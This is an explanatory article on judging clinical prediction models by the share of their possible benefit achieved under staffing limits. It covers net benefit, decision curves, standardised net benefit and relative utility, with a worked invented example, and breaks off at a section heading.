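# How much of a predictive model's possible benefit is achieved: scoring models between treating nobody and an unconstrained best case

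## What does it mean to say that a model achieves half of its possible benefit?

Predictive models estimate the probability that a patient has a condition or will have an event, such as a malignant ovarian tumour or death within a year. Hospitals use these estimates to decide who should get an intervention that would be too costly or too harmful to give to everyone. The hospital chooses a cut-off, and software flags every patient whose predicted risk reaches it. Someone must then act on the flag for the patient to benefit.

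A patient whom a model flags correctly may still not benefit, because acting on the flag can take several steps. *Tutorial (PAD)*, the guide to APLUS, a software library that simulates hospital workflows, works through a model for peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries in the limbs that doctors often miss. A risk above the cut-off puts an alert in the patient's electronic record during a clinic visit. The doctor may not read it. A doctor who does may order a test, and a patient with a bad result may then need a specialist who can see only two patients a day.

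In *A framework for making predictive models useful in practice*, Jung, Kashyap and colleagues (2020) measured how much benefit is lost when staff can't follow up every patient a model flags. They studied advance care planning at Stanford Hospital, in which seriously ill patients discuss and set out what care they want. If staff have time for only one such conversation a day, the second and third patients flagged that day gain nothing, even if the model was right about both. The researchers set the result of treating nobody at 0 per cent and the result of following up every flag at 100 per cent, then reported where a workflow with realistic limits would fall. A model that achieves half of its possible benefit is at 50 per cent on this scale.

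Simulations of this kind have since become routine at Stanford. Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues (2024) write in *Standing on FURM ground* that every AI system proposed for use at Stanford Health Care must be assessed, and that the first stage includes estimating the benefit the workflow can deliver with the staff available. The study protocol *Computable Phenotype for Identifying Undiagnosed Hypermobile Ehlers-Danlos Syndrome* includes a similar simulation for a model that looks for missed cases of a connective-tissue disorder, to be run before anyone commits serious money to deploying the model.

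### Four outcomes and what each is worth

Call a person who has the condition, or will have the event, a case, and anyone else a non-case. Each person either gets the intervention or does not, which makes four possible outcomes:

- **True positive:** a case who gets the intervention.
- **False positive:** a non-case who gets it.
- **False negative:** a case who does not get it.
- **True negative:** a non-case who does not get it.

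Statisticians usually define true positives and false negatives by whether the model flags a person, regardless of treatment. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, call a case a true positive if the model puts that person in the high-risk group. But a flagged case who goes untreated is no better off than one the model missed, and Jung and colleagues count that patient as a false negative. The two definitions agree when staff act on every flag and differ when staff cannot.

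Each outcome then gets a utility, which is its value in a unit chosen to suit the purpose of the intervention. For a programme to prevent hospital readmissions, Callahan and colleagues suggest counting the days a patient spends in hospital in the six months after discharge. For one that screens emergency patients for a severe type of heart attack, they suggest the time a patient waits before being seen. The APLUS tutorial uses quality-of-life weights, where 1 is a year in full health. A person with moderate artery disease scores 0.85 untreated and 0.9 on medication, while a healthy person on the medication scores 0.95.

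A treatment decision depends on the difference that treatment makes. In the artery example, medication benefits a moderate case by 0.05 and harms a healthy person by the same amount, so one needless prescription cancels one useful one. In advance care planning, a useful conversation saves more than a needless one costs. Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, gives figures in *How Do We Ensure that Healthcare AI is Useful?* (2022), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. He says a conversation with a patient whom the model correctly flagged saves about $8,400, and a conversation with a patient who did not need it costs about $3,300. Very roughly, he says, the hospital breaks even if the model is right one time in three.

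Even when nobody states the utilities, the cut-off for treatment implies them. ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant, helps surgeons choose between conservative and advanced surgery. Van Calster and colleagues note that a common recommendation is to choose advanced surgery from a risk of 10 per cent. A surgeon who follows that rule accepts up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a malignant tumour, and so treats the benefit to a patient with a malignant tumour as nine times the harm to a patient without one. Utilities are partly judgements, and clinicians from different countries proposed cut-offs from 5 to 40 per cent. A surgeon using the lowest of these would accept up to 19 unnecessary operations for each one on a malignant tumour, and a surgeon using the highest would accept up to 1.5.

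### Why a measure of accuracy is not enough

Most studies of predictive models instead report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. The curve plots the proportion of cases with a predicted risk above each possible cut-off against the proportion of non-cases above it. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen case has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen non-case. A model that cannot distinguish cases from non-cases scores 0.5, and a perfect model scores 1.

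The AUROC depends only on how the model ranks people, so it can stay the same while the benefit disappears. Van Calster and colleagues show this with ADNEX, which had an AUROC of 0.91 in a group of 894 women. If every predicted risk were divided by 100, the AUROC would still be 0.91, but no woman's predicted risk could exceed 1 per cent, and a surgeon who applied the 10 per cent cut-off would give advanced surgery to nobody. They conclude that there is no value of the AUROC above which a model counts as useful. *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores*, which covers models for appendicitis in children, similarly concludes that, without other measures, we can learn very little from a high AUROC about what would happen if doctors used the model.

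The AUROC is still useful for what it measures. Van Calster and colleagues defend it against several critics and want researchers to keep reporting it, alongside a measure that accounts for the consequences of decisions. But the AUROC does not account for staff capacity. If a hospital cut its advance care planning conversations from five a day to one, the model's AUROC would not change.

### The share achieved

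To put a workflow on the percentage scale, an analyst compares average utilities per person under different policies. For any policy, the average is

average utility = (TP × U_TP + FP × U_FP + FN × U_FN + TN × U_TN) ÷ N

where TP, FP, FN and TN are the numbers of people with each outcome, each U is the utility of that outcome, and N is the number of people altogether.

Two of the policies need no model. *Treat none* gives the intervention to nobody, and *treat all* gives it to everybody. The APLUS tutorial simulates them by setting every patient's predicted risk to 0 or to 1. The other two averages come from using the model. *Optimistic utility* is the average when staff act on every flag, with no limits on time, beds or attention. *Achieved utility* is the average when the same model runs within the real limits of the workflow. Then

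share achieved = (achieved utility − treat-none utility) ÷ (optimistic utility − treat-none utility)

The formula does not include the utility of treating everyone, but analysts put it on the same scale for comparison, since a hospital that could treat everyone may not need a model. Both ends of the scale are choices, and changing either one would change the percentage for the same workflow. The formula also works only if acting on every flag does more good than treating nobody, because otherwise there is no gain to take a share of.

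The plotting code in APLUS applies this formula, but it uses the lowest utility of any policy in the chart as the floor and labels it "Treat None". This is correct as long as treating nobody is the worst policy in the chart. If some policy did more harm than good, that policy would become the zero point, and every other percentage would be too high.

In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 patients are cases. Treating a case gains 10 units, treating a non-case loses 1, and leaving anyone untreated scores 0. The model flags 200 patients, 80 of whom are cases. The staff can treat only 100 of those 200, chosen at random, so on average they treat 40 cases and 60 non-cases.

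| | Utility each | Treat none | Optimistic | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 10 | 0 | 80 | 40 |
| False positives | −1 | 0 | 120 | 60 |
| False negatives | 0 | 100 | 20 | 60 |
| True negatives | 0 | 900 | 780 | 840 |
| Total utility | | 0 | 680 | 340 |
| Average per person | | 0 | 0.68 | 0.34 |

Acting on every flag would yield a benefit of 80 × 10 − 120 × 1 = 680 units. The staff achieve 40 × 10 − 60 × 1 = 340 units. The share achieved is 340 ÷ 680, or 50 per cent.

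That figure differs from the proportion of cases who get treated, which is 40 out of 100. Of the other 60, the model never flagged 20. These 20 do not lower the share achieved, because more staff would not have helped them. The model did flag the remaining 40, but nobody could act on those flags, which is why the workflow falls short of 100 per cent.

The table also shows why accuracy, the proportion of people classified correctly, can favor the worse choice. The model classifies 860 of the 1,000 patients correctly (80 cases and 780 non-cases), while a rule that declares everyone a non-case classifies 900 correctly. A hospital that chose by accuracy would drop the model and treat nobody, giving up all 680 units.

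### Why the percentage needs no dollar values

The 10 and the 1 in the example have no unit. They could be hundreds of dollars or weeks of healthy life, and the answer would still be 50 per cent. To see why, suppose an analyst restates all four utilities by multiplying each by a positive constant *a* and adding a constant *b*. Every person has exactly one outcome, so the average for each policy changes in the same way. Write A for achieved utility, O for optimistic utility and T for treat-none utility. The new share is

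[(aA + b) − (aT + b)] ÷ [(aO + b) − (aT + b)] = a(A − T) ÷ a(O − T) = (A − T) ÷ (O − T)

The constant *b* drops out in the subtractions and *a* drops out in the division.

Suppose one unit is worth $1,000 and every patient also incurs $5,000 in costs whatever happens. Average utility per person is then −$5,000 under treat none, −$4,660 with the limited staff and −$4,320 in the optimistic case. The gains over treat none are $340 and $680, so the share is still 50 per cent. The treat-none value has to be subtracted before dividing. Otherwise, −4,660 divided by −4,320 gives 108 per cent, which would imply that the short-staffed hospital did better than the one with no limits.

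Jung and colleagues used health spending after discharge as their utility because a randomised trial had measured it. They did not regard saving money as the purpose of advance care planning, which is meant to give patients the care they want. Reporting fractions of the best case let them avoid tying the analysis to particular dollar amounts. They add that the same approach would work with utilities in other units, such as the amount of unwanted care avoided.

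The same approach works when utility is measured in something other than dollars, but the percentage might change. Let B be what a case gains from treatment and H what a non-case loses from it. A policy's total gain over treating nobody is then TP × B − FP × H, so the share achieved depends on the utilities only through the ratio of H to B. Switching from dollars to euros doesn't change that ratio, but switching to patients' comfort may well change it, because a needless conversation that costs $3,300 of staff time need not cause a comparable amount of distress.

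In the invented example even this would make no difference, because random selection halves both the true and the false positives. But if 60 of the 100 patients the staff treated had been cases, instead of 40, the share achieved would be 560 ÷ 680, or 82 per cent. If the harm of treating a non-case were then 2 units instead of 1, the share for the same patients would be 520 ÷ 560, or 93 per cent. An analyst doesn't have to express benefit and harm in dollars, but still has to decide how many needless treatments one useful treatment is worth.

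## Why compare a model with treating nobody and treating everybody?

Deciding how many needless treatments one useful treatment is worth also settles which patients to treat. Treating a patient who has probability *p* of being a case brings an expected gain of *p* × B and an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × H, where B is again a case's gain and H a non-case's loss. Treatment is worthwhile when the gain is larger, which, as Rousson and Zumbrunn show in *Decision curve analysis revisited* (2011), happens when

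*p* > H ÷ (H + B)

The quantity on the right is the *treatment threshold*. In the invented example it is 1 ÷ (1 + 10) = 1/11, or about 9 per cent. For advance care planning, Nigam Shah's dollar figures give a threshold of 28 per cent.

The threshold can differ between patients. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (2019), Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg suggest that a doctor deciding on a prostate biopsy might set it lower for a patient with young children who is very worried about cancer, and higher for one who dislikes invasive procedures. The threshold also depends on how well the treatment works. Suppose a drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but gives 1 per cent of patients an equally serious side effect. Its benefit and harm are equal for a patient with a 10 per cent risk of heart attack. If the drug cut the risk by a fifth, they would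 be equal at 5 per cent. Some thresholds are official policy. *Developing clinical prediction models* cites the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which recommends cholesterol-lowering treatment from a ten-year risk of heart attack or stroke of 10 per cent.

All of this assumes that the predictions are well calibrated, meaning that among patients with a predicted risk of 9 per cent, about 9 in 100 turn out to be cases.

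### Net benefit

Dividing a policy's total gain over treating nobody, TP × B − FP × H, by the number of people and by B gives the *net benefit*:

net benefit = TP ÷ N − (FP ÷ N) × H ÷ B

The ratio H ÷ B equals the odds of the treatment threshold, *t* ÷ (1 − *t*), so an analyst who knows *t* does not need B and H separately. At a threshold of 1/11, the odds are 1 to 10, so each false positive cancels a tenth of a true positive.

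| Policy in the invented example | Cases treated | Non-cases treated | Total gain | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Treat all | 100 | 900 | 100 | 0.010 |
| Model, staff for 100 patients | 40 | 60 | 340 | 0.034 |
| Model, every flag acted on | 80 | 120 | 680 | 0.068 |

Vickers and colleagues explain the unit by comparison with net profit. A net benefit of 0.068 is worth as much as treating 6.8 cases per 100 patients without treating anybody needlessly. Treat none always has a net benefit of zero, so the share achieved is just one net benefit divided by another: 0.034 ÷ 0.068, or 50 per cent. (The numerator, the net benefit left under a capacity constraint, is also known as realised net benefit.)

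For treat all, the true positives are all the cases and the false positives are everyone else. If π is the event rate, the proportion of people who are cases, then

net benefit of treat all = π − (1 − π) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)

This is positive when π is greater than *t* and negative when π is less than *t*. Without a model, a doctor's best estimate of anybody's risk is the event rate, so everyone looks worth treating if that rate is above the threshold, and nobody does if it is below. In the invented example, the event rate is 10 per cent and the threshold is about 9 per cent, so treating everybody is slightly better than treating nobody. It gains 100 × 10 − 900 × 1 = 100 units. If only 50 of the 1,000 patients were cases, treating everybody would lose 450 units, and treating nobody would be the better default.

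A model has to do better than both treating nobody and treating everybody. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) gives two checks for this. The model beats treating nobody if the event rate among the people it flags is above the threshold, and it beats treating everybody if the event rate among the people it does not flag is below the threshold. The invented model passes both. Of the 200 patients it flags, 40 per cent are cases, and of the 800 it does not flag, 2.5 per cent are. Leaving those 800 untreated loses 10 units for each of the 20 cases but saves 1 unit for each of the 780 non-cases. The net gain of 580 units is the model's lead over treating everybody.

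A model that ranks patients well can still fail these checks if its predicted risks are systematically too high or too low. When they are too high, the model flags people who should not be treated, and Hoessly notes that it may then do worse than treating nobody, mainly at thresholds above the event rate. When they are too low, it misses too many cases and may do worse than treating everybody, mainly at thresholds below the event rate.

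### Reading a decision curve

Doctors and patients disagree about the threshold, so the net benefit at a single threshold will not satisfy everyone. In *Decision curve analysis* (2006), Vickers and Elkin proposed calculating net benefit at many thresholds and plotting it against the threshold. They tried this on models that predict whether prostate cancer has spread to the seminal vesicles. At each threshold, the analyst counts everyone whose predicted risk reaches it as flagged.

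The line for treating nobody is flat at zero. The line for treating everybody starts at the event rate on the far left, where needless treatment is given almost no weight, then falls and crosses zero where the threshold equals the event rate. The model is worth using at thresholds where its curve is above both lines.

*Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine*, published in 2026, has a fairly typical decision curve. About 15 per cent of the people studied had a cardiovascular event, and the net benefit of treating everybody falls to zero at roughly that threshold. The model has a higher net benefit than treating everybody or treating nobody from a threshold of 5 per cent to about 38 per cent. Without the model, a doctor who would intervene from a risk of 10 per cent would do better to treat everybody, while one who would wait for 20 per cent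 would do better to treat nobody.

The curve matters only at thresholds people would actually use. In the prostate example of Vickers and colleagues, a hypothetical study in which 10 per cent of the men have aggressive cancer, the model is worse than biopsying everyone only at thresholds below 2 or 3 per cent. Few doctors would use such a low threshold for a painful procedure that can cause sepsis, though some might for a skin biopsy. *Seven Common Errors in Decision Curve Analysis* describes the opposite situation, a cancer model that does well only at thresholds between 25 and 50 per cent. Doctors usually order that biopsy at a threshold of around 10 per cent, where the model is worse than biopsying everyone. An investigator could still truthfully write that the model showed net benefit "over a wide range of threshold probabilities", but this would not help anyone decide on a biopsy.

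Comparing the height of the curve at different thresholds is also a mistake. Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, point out that net benefit always counts a true positive as 1 but changes the weight of a false positive with the threshold, so two points on the same curve reflect different value judgments. *Machine Learning Models for Sepsis* sensibly measures a model's lead over the better default at the same threshold, but then wrongly picks the threshold with the highest net benefit as the best one to operate at. That tends to favour low thresholds, because the formula gives needless treatment almost no weight there.

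### Measuring from the better default

In the invented example, the hospital could gain 100 units by treating everybody, with no model at all. If that is a real option, those 100 units are not the model's doing. Taking them off both the achieved and the optimistic gain leaves

(340 − 100) ÷ (680 − 100) = 240 ÷ 580

or 41 per cent instead of 50. A related measure, relative utility, also starts from the better default, but it takes perfect prediction as its ceiling.

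Treat none need not be the zero point. Rousson and Zumbrunn define a second version of net benefit, for the untreated, which adds units for each non-case a policy spares from treatment and subtracts units for each case it misses. Treat all therefore scores zero. In the invented example, the workflow with limited staff spares 840 non-cases and misses 60 cases, for 840 × 1 − 60 × 10 = 240 units. Acting on every flag yields 780 × 1 − 20 × 10 = 580 units, so the workflow again achieves 41 per cent of the best case. The difference between the two policies is 340 units on either version, but that difference as a fraction of the best case depends on whether treat none or treat all scores zero.

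The choice of baseline has only a mild effect in the invented example because the event rate and threshold are so close together. Suppose treating a case gained 19 units instead of 10, which would lower the threshold to 5 per cent. Treat all would then gain 1,000 units, the workflow with limited staff 700, and acting on every flag 1,400. The share achieved would still be 50 per cent measured from treat none, but −75 per cent measured from treat all.

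Published models can show a similar contrast. *Development and validation of a predictive model for short-term symptom relief*, a 2026 study of poisoning with organophosphates, a class of pesticides, tested its model on 42 new patients. At a threshold of 10 per cent, the model had a net benefit of 0.254, compared with zero for treating nobody and 0.233 for treating everybody. About 92 per cent of the gain over treating nobody was therefore available without the model. At a threshold of 20 per cent, the model had a net benefit of 0.214 and treating everybody had 0.137, so treating everybody would have achieved only 64 per cent of the gain. With so few patients these figures are very uncertain (the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 0.254 runs from 0.127 to 0.384), but they show that comparing a model only with treating nobody can hide how much of the gain is available without it.

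The same study also expresses the model's lead over treating everybody as the number of needless interventions avoided. At a threshold of 10 per cent, one true positive counts as much as nine false positives, so a lead of 0.021 equals about 19 fewer needless interventions per 100 patients. Vickers and colleagues recommend this unit whenever treating everybody is the usual practice. It does not change which policy is best, but it makes clear that the model is meant to spare patients needless interventions.

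When events are rare, treating everybody is too easy a default to beat. *Clinical, endoscopic, and pathological features of synchronous multiple early-stage colorectal cancer* includes a model for finding patients who have more than one early bowel cancer at the same time. In the data used to build the model, at a threshold of 20 per cent, treating everybody had a net benefit of −0.196 and the model had a net benefit of 0.0014. The model was far better than treating everybody, but its advantage over treating nobody was equivalent to only about 1.4 correctly treated cases per 1,000 patients.

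### Treating everybody with limited staff

The 41 per cent figure also has a weakness, because the hospital would need places for 1,000 patients to treat everybody in the invented example, while the workflow has places for only 100. If the staff had to apply treat all within the same limit, they would fill the 100 places at random, reaching on average 10 cases and 90 non-cases. The gain would be 10 × 10 − 90 × 1 = 10 units, not 100. From that starting point, the share achieved is (340 − 10) ÷ (680 − 10), or 49 per cent.

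Moreover, any hospital with the staff to treat all 1,000 patients could also act on all 200 flags. It would be choosing between 680 units with the model and 100 without, so the 340 units achieved by a short-staffed hospital would be irrelevant. When the intervention itself is limited, for example by a specialist's time or the number of hospital beds, the fair comparison is therefore with the constrained version of treat all.

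Treating everybody without constraints is a real alternative when the bottleneck affects only the model's workflow. Suppose half the gains disappear because doctors don't read the alerts, and the intervention is a cheap blood test that the laboratory could add to every patient's routine order. The hospital can then treat everybody without hiring anyone, so 41 per cent is the right figure.

Decision curves usually include the option of treating everybody, even when supplies are short. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Validation of the Toronto recurrence inference using machine-learning for post-transplant hepatocellular carcinoma*, tested TRIUMPH, a model that predicts whether liver cancer will come back after a transplant. Such a model is needed because donor livers are scarce, but the study still compares it with intervening on all patients and on none. Li and colleagues try to account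 for the shortage by treating the threshold as a measure of how many organs are available. This doesn't work, because the formula has no term for supply. Raising the threshold gives each false positive more weight, whether there are ten livers or a thousand. Millard and colleagues treat a fixed budget as a separate way to choose a cut-off, in which the hospital flags as many people as its budget allows it to help. A cut-off chosen this way may be practical, but it doesn't show whether the next person on the list would have benefited.

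### Current practice as the baseline

Most hospitals already have some way of deciding whom to treat, so it is more useful to measure how much a model would add to that than to compare the model with treating nobody or everybody.

Sometimes one of the simple defaults describes current practice well. Vickers and colleagues give an example of each from prostate cancer. Urologists routinely biopsy men with a high blood level of prostate-specific antigen, so current practice for these men is treat all. They do not routinely biopsy men with a low level, some of whom have aggressive cancer, so current practice for that group is treat none. Treat none is also a reasonable approximation when a programme is new and hardly anyone would receive it without the model.

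Measuring from treat none overstates what the model adds when doctors already choose patients with some success. Suppose that in the invented example doctors filled the 100 places by their own judgement and picked 25 cases, much better than the 10 expected at random but fewer than the 40 found by the model. Their gain would be 25 × 10 − 75 × 1 = 175 units, so the model would add 165 units, not 340. Measured from current practice, the share achieved would be (340 − 175) ÷ (680 − 175), or 33 per cent. If the doctors picked 40 cases on their own, the model would add nothing. The share measured from treat none would be 50 per cent in both situations.

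An analyst can score treating nobody and treating everybody from the event rate and the threshold alone, but has to observe current practice to score it. That is probably much of the reason the first two are popular comparisons. *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules* reports that researchers often don't compare a rule with doctors' judgement until they study its impact in practice. Some methodologists want this comparison done earlier, since a rule that adds nothing to judgement does not need an impact study.

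### How often models beat the alternatives

In *Generalizability of Cardiovascular Disease Clinical Prediction Models* (2022), Gulati, Upshaw and colleagues tested 104 published heart disease models on patients from clinical trials that the models' developers had not used. In 132 of these tests, they could compare the model's net benefit with that of treating everybody or treating nobody, whichever was higher. In 91 per cent of those 132 tests, the model did worse than the better default at one or more of the thresholds they tried, which ranged from half to twice the event rate.

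| Threshold | Tests in which the model did worse than the better default |
|---|---|
| Half the event rate | 55% |
| Equal to the event rate | 8% |
| Twice the event rate | 44% |

The middle row is low because both defaults have a net benefit of zero when the threshold equals the event rate, and zero is the least a model ever has to beat. A typical patient is then a borderline case, so even weak information can improve the decision. When the threshold is half the event rate, treating everyone already has a considerable net benefit, and the model has to identify people whose risk is less than half the average. The invented example, with a threshold of 9 per cent and an event rate of 10 per cent, is close to the point where a model can most easily improve on the defaults.

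Gulati and colleagues counted a model as potentially harmful if it fell below the better default at any threshold in the range, including ones no doctor would use. They acknowledge that the resulting figure of 91 per cent may be unduly pessimistic. The trials were also fairly old, and their participants resembled one another more than ordinary patients do, which makes cases harder to tell from non-cases. Poor calibration was a large part of the problem. When the researchers shifted each model's predictions to match the event rate in the new patients, the figure fell from 91 to 73 per cent, and when they also corrected the spread of the predictions, it fell to 53 per cent. They corrected and tested the models on the same patients, so a hospital would probably see a smaller improvement.

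There is less evidence on whether new models beat existing scores, and what there is suggests small gains. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* (Magouliotis, Sicouri and colleagues, 2026) reviews machine-learning models that predict deaths and complications after heart surgery, for which surgeons already have good scores such as EuroSCORE II. In a comparison covering more than 220,000 adults, the best machine-learning models had an AUROC of about 0.83, against about 0.82 for EuroSCORE II, and were no better calibrated. A decision curve favoured some of the new models, but the researchers who ran the comparison thought the clinical impact modest. The review found that most studies in the field do not report net benefit. It is a narrative review of selected studies, so it cannot give a success rate.

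The choice of existing score can make a model look better than it is, just as comparing it with treating nobody can. EuroSCORE II substantially underestimates deaths among patients with a tear in the first part of the aorta, and Magouliotis and colleagues warn that beating it in that group proves little. GERAADA, a score designed for those patients, would be a much harder test. Li and colleagues compared TRIUMPH with three existing scores, and TRIUMPH had the highest net benefit of the four up to a threshold of 60 per cent. It also ranked patients better than two of them, but its lead over the third, HALT-HCC, could be due to chance.

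Comparisons with clinicians used to be rare. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules*, from 2015, screened 10,155 titles and abstracts and included 31 studies, nearly half of them about blood clots in the lungs or leg veins. Such comparisons are more common in at least one recent group of cancer models. *Externally validated and clinically useful machine learning algorithms to support patient-related decision-making* covers 56 studies, of which 40 compared the model with clinicians, 15 with an established tool and one with both. But the review looked for models already validated and clinically useful, and most published models would not have qualified. The comparisons were also fairly small, averaging 12 clinicians per model.

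## Should 100 per cent mean perfect prediction or the same model without limits?

The workflow in the invented example scores 50 per cent because the calculation treats 680 units, the gain from acting on every flag, as the best possible result. But the model misses 20 of the 100 cases and flags 120 people who don't need treatment. If the hospital could identify exactly the 100 cases, treating them would gain 100 × 10 = 1,000 units, and the workflow's 340 units would score 34 per cent.

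Both percentages are correct, but they use different ceilings. Optimistic utility keeps the model's errors but removes the limits on staff, time and beds, while perfect-prediction utility removes the errors too. Jung and colleagues used optimistic utility as their ceiling, which suited a study of how healthcare delivery affects the benefit of a given model. Statisticians assessing the model itself have tended to measure it against perfect prediction.

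### Standardised net benefit

Net benefit is highest when a policy treats every case and nobody else, and it then equals the event rate. Rousson and Zumbrunn draw this maximum as a flat line above the decision curves and label it "omniscient". In their data from the Framingham Heart Study, 1,403 of 4,658 people died of coronary heart disease within 30 years, so no model could have had a net benefit above 0.30. In the invented example the maximum is 0.1, so the model's net benefit of 0.068 is about two thirds of what anyone could achieve, though it would look tiny to a reader who assumed that the scale runs up to 1.

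Kerr, Brown and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing the Clinical Impact of Risk Prediction Models With Decision Curves*, therefore divide net benefit by the event rate and call the result *standardised net benefit*. Written out in full,

standardised net benefit = TPR − [*t* ÷ (1 − *t*)] × [(1 − π) ÷ π] × FPR

TPR, the true-positive rate, is the proportion of cases the model flags, and FPR, the false-positive rate, is the proportion of non-cases it flags. As before, *t* is the treatment threshold and π is the event rate. The invented model flags 80 per cent of cases and 13.3 per cent of non-cases, so its standardised net benefit is 0.8 − 0.1 × 9 × 0.133 = 0.68, or 68 per cent.

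*Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* explains that the formula gives credit when cases get the intervention and reduces that credit when non-cases get it too.

Kerr and colleagues find the standardised version slightly easier to interpret, because its maximum is always 1. Using a model that scores 68 per cent is worth as much as treating 68 per cent of the cases and nobody else.

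A score with a maximum of 1 can be read as a share only if its zero is also meaningful. Rousson and Zumbrunn propose an "overall net benefit", which adds the net benefit for the treated to the net benefit for the untreated and also reaches 1 under perfect prediction. The invented model scores 0.648 on it. But treating nobody scores −0.1 and treating everybody scores 0.01. Neither default scores exactly zero, so the model's score does not mean that it achieves 64.8 per cent of the possible benefit.

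Another approach measures how far a model falls short of the ceiling. Millard and Flach (2025) compare decision curves with cost curves, which show expected loss instead of expected utility. The invented model loses 20 × 10 units on missed cases and 120 × 1 on needless treatments, for a total of 320. Treating nobody loses 1,000, so the model prevents 68 per cent of the avoidable loss.

### Relative utility

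Standardised net benefit sets its zero at treating nobody, so in the invented example the model's score includes the 100 units that treating everybody would gain anyway. *Using relative utility curves to evaluate risk prediction* (Baker, Cook and colleagues, 2009) sets out a measure that leaves those units out. *Relative utility* is the model's gain over the better default, treating everybody or treating nobody, divided by the gain of perfect prediction over the same default. (Meteorologists have a measure of the same kind for forecasts, called relative economic value.) The invented model's relative utility is (680 − 100) ÷ (1,000 − 100), or 64 per cent.

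The formula depends on which default is better. Dudbridge (2020), in *Criteria for evaluating risk prediction of multiple outcomes*, gives both versions. When the threshold is at or above the event rate, treating nobody is at least as good as treating everybody, and relative utility is the same as standardised net benefit. When the threshold is at or below the event rate,

relative utility = (1 − FPR) − [(1 − *t*) ÷ *t*] × [π ÷ (1 − π)] × (1 − TPR)

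Relative utility is the net benefit for the untreated divided by its maximum, the proportion of people who are non-cases. The invented model spares 86.7 per cent of non-cases from treatment and misses 20 per cent of cases, so its relative utility is 0.867 − 10 × (1 ÷ 9) × 0.2 = 0.644.

Treat all and treat none are equal when the threshold equals the event rate. The two terms in square brackets then multiply to 1 in both formulas. Standardised net benefit becomes TPR − FPR, and the other formula becomes (1 − FPR) − (1 − TPR), which also equals TPR − FPR. In the invented example, this happens if treating a case gains 9 units instead of 10. The model then gains 80 × 9 − 120 = 600 units out of a possible 900, or 67 per cent, which matches a TPR of 80 per cent minus an FPR of 13.3 per cent.

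The next table varies the gain per case and leaves everything else alone, including the 200 flags. (A sensible hospital would move its cut-off as the threshold changed.)

| Gain per case treated | Threshold | Treat all | Model, every flag acted on | Perfect prediction | Standardised net benefit | Relative utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | −500 | 200 | 400 | 50% | 50% |
| 9 | 10% | 0 | 600 | 900 | 67% | 67% |
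| 10 | 9% | 100 | 680 | 1,000 | 68% | 64% |
| 19 | 5% | 1,000 | 1,400 | 1,900 | 74% | 44% |

Kerr and colleagues write that standardised net benefit is "also known as the relative utility". The two measures are the same in the top two rows of the table but not in the bottom two. They also differ in one of Kerr and colleagues' own examples, in which 10 per cent of people have the outcome and the threshold is 6 per cent. The model in that example has a standardised net benefit of 55 per cent, which Kerr and colleagues describe as a bit more than half of the maximum achievable utility. They also report that treating everybody would score 43 per cent. Compared with treating everybody, the model provides only just over a fifth of what perfect prediction would add.

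The difference between the true-positive and false-positive rates, called the Youden index, has a much longer history as a measure of accuracy. Rousson and Zumbrunn trace it back to an 1884 paper by Charles Peirce. Researchers often choose the cut-off that maximizes it. However, the index is a valid measure of benefit only where the threshold equals the event rate, and a cut-off chosen this way can do badly at other thresholds. In the Framingham data, the cut-off with the highest Youden index was 0.306. For doctors whose own threshold was much higher or lower, using that cut-off was worse than treating everybody or treating nobody.

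Both of Dudbridge's formulas assume that making a prediction costs almost nothing. That is reasonable if software reads data already in the patient's record, but not if the model needs a new blood test. Baker and colleagues account for this with their "test threshold", the smallest number of tests that someone must be willing to trade for one true positive if testing is to be worthwhile. The invented model's lead of 580 units over treating everybody is worth 58 true positives per 1,000 patients tested, or one for every 17. A hospital unwilling to do 17 tests for a benefit worth one true positive would do better to treat everybody.

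### Splitting the percentage in two

An analyst does not have to choose between the ceilings, because each percentage can be worked out from the other. Write A for achieved utility, O for optimistic utility, P for perfect-prediction utility and T for treat-none utility. Then

(A − T) ÷ (P − T) = [(A − T) ÷ (O − T)] × [(O − T) ÷ (P − T)]

because the two O − T terms cancel. In words, the share of the perfect benefit equals the share achieved multiplied by the optimistic gain's share of the perfect gain. In the invented example,

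340 ÷ 1,000 = (340 ÷ 680) × (680 ÷ 1,000)

or 34 per cent = 50 per cent × 68 per cent. The 50 per cent measures the workflow. The 68 per cent measures the model, and is simply its standardised net benefit.

Keeping the two shares separate helps because very different hospitals can have the same product. A second hospital with the same kind of patients could have a weaker model, which flags 100 people, 40 of them cases. Its staff treat all 100 and gain 40 × 10 − 60 = 340 units. This hospital also gets 34 per cent of the perfect benefit, but its share achieved is 100 per cent and its model's share of the perfect gain is 34 per cent. The original hospital left 40 cases untreated because nobody could act on their flags, whereas the second missed 60 cases that its model never flagged, and hiring more staff would help none of those 60.

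All the terms must be measured from the same baseline. Measured from treat all, the share achieved is 41 per cent and the relative utility is 64 per cent, and their product is 27 per cent, which correctly equals 240 ÷ 900. Multiplying the 50 per cent measured from treat none by the relative utility of 64 per cent gives 32 per cent, which isn't a share of anything. This mistake is easy to make if a hospital's analysts compute the share achieved themselves and take the relative utility from a published paper.

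The share achieved also does not completely separate the effect of the workflow from that of the model. A perfect model would flag only 100 patients, as many as the staff can treat. Replacing the existing model with it, without hiring anyone, would raise the share achieved from 50 to 100 per cent. The share achieved therefore measures how well a workflow handles one particular model's flags, which is partly why it can rank two models in the wrong order.

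### A high share from a useless model

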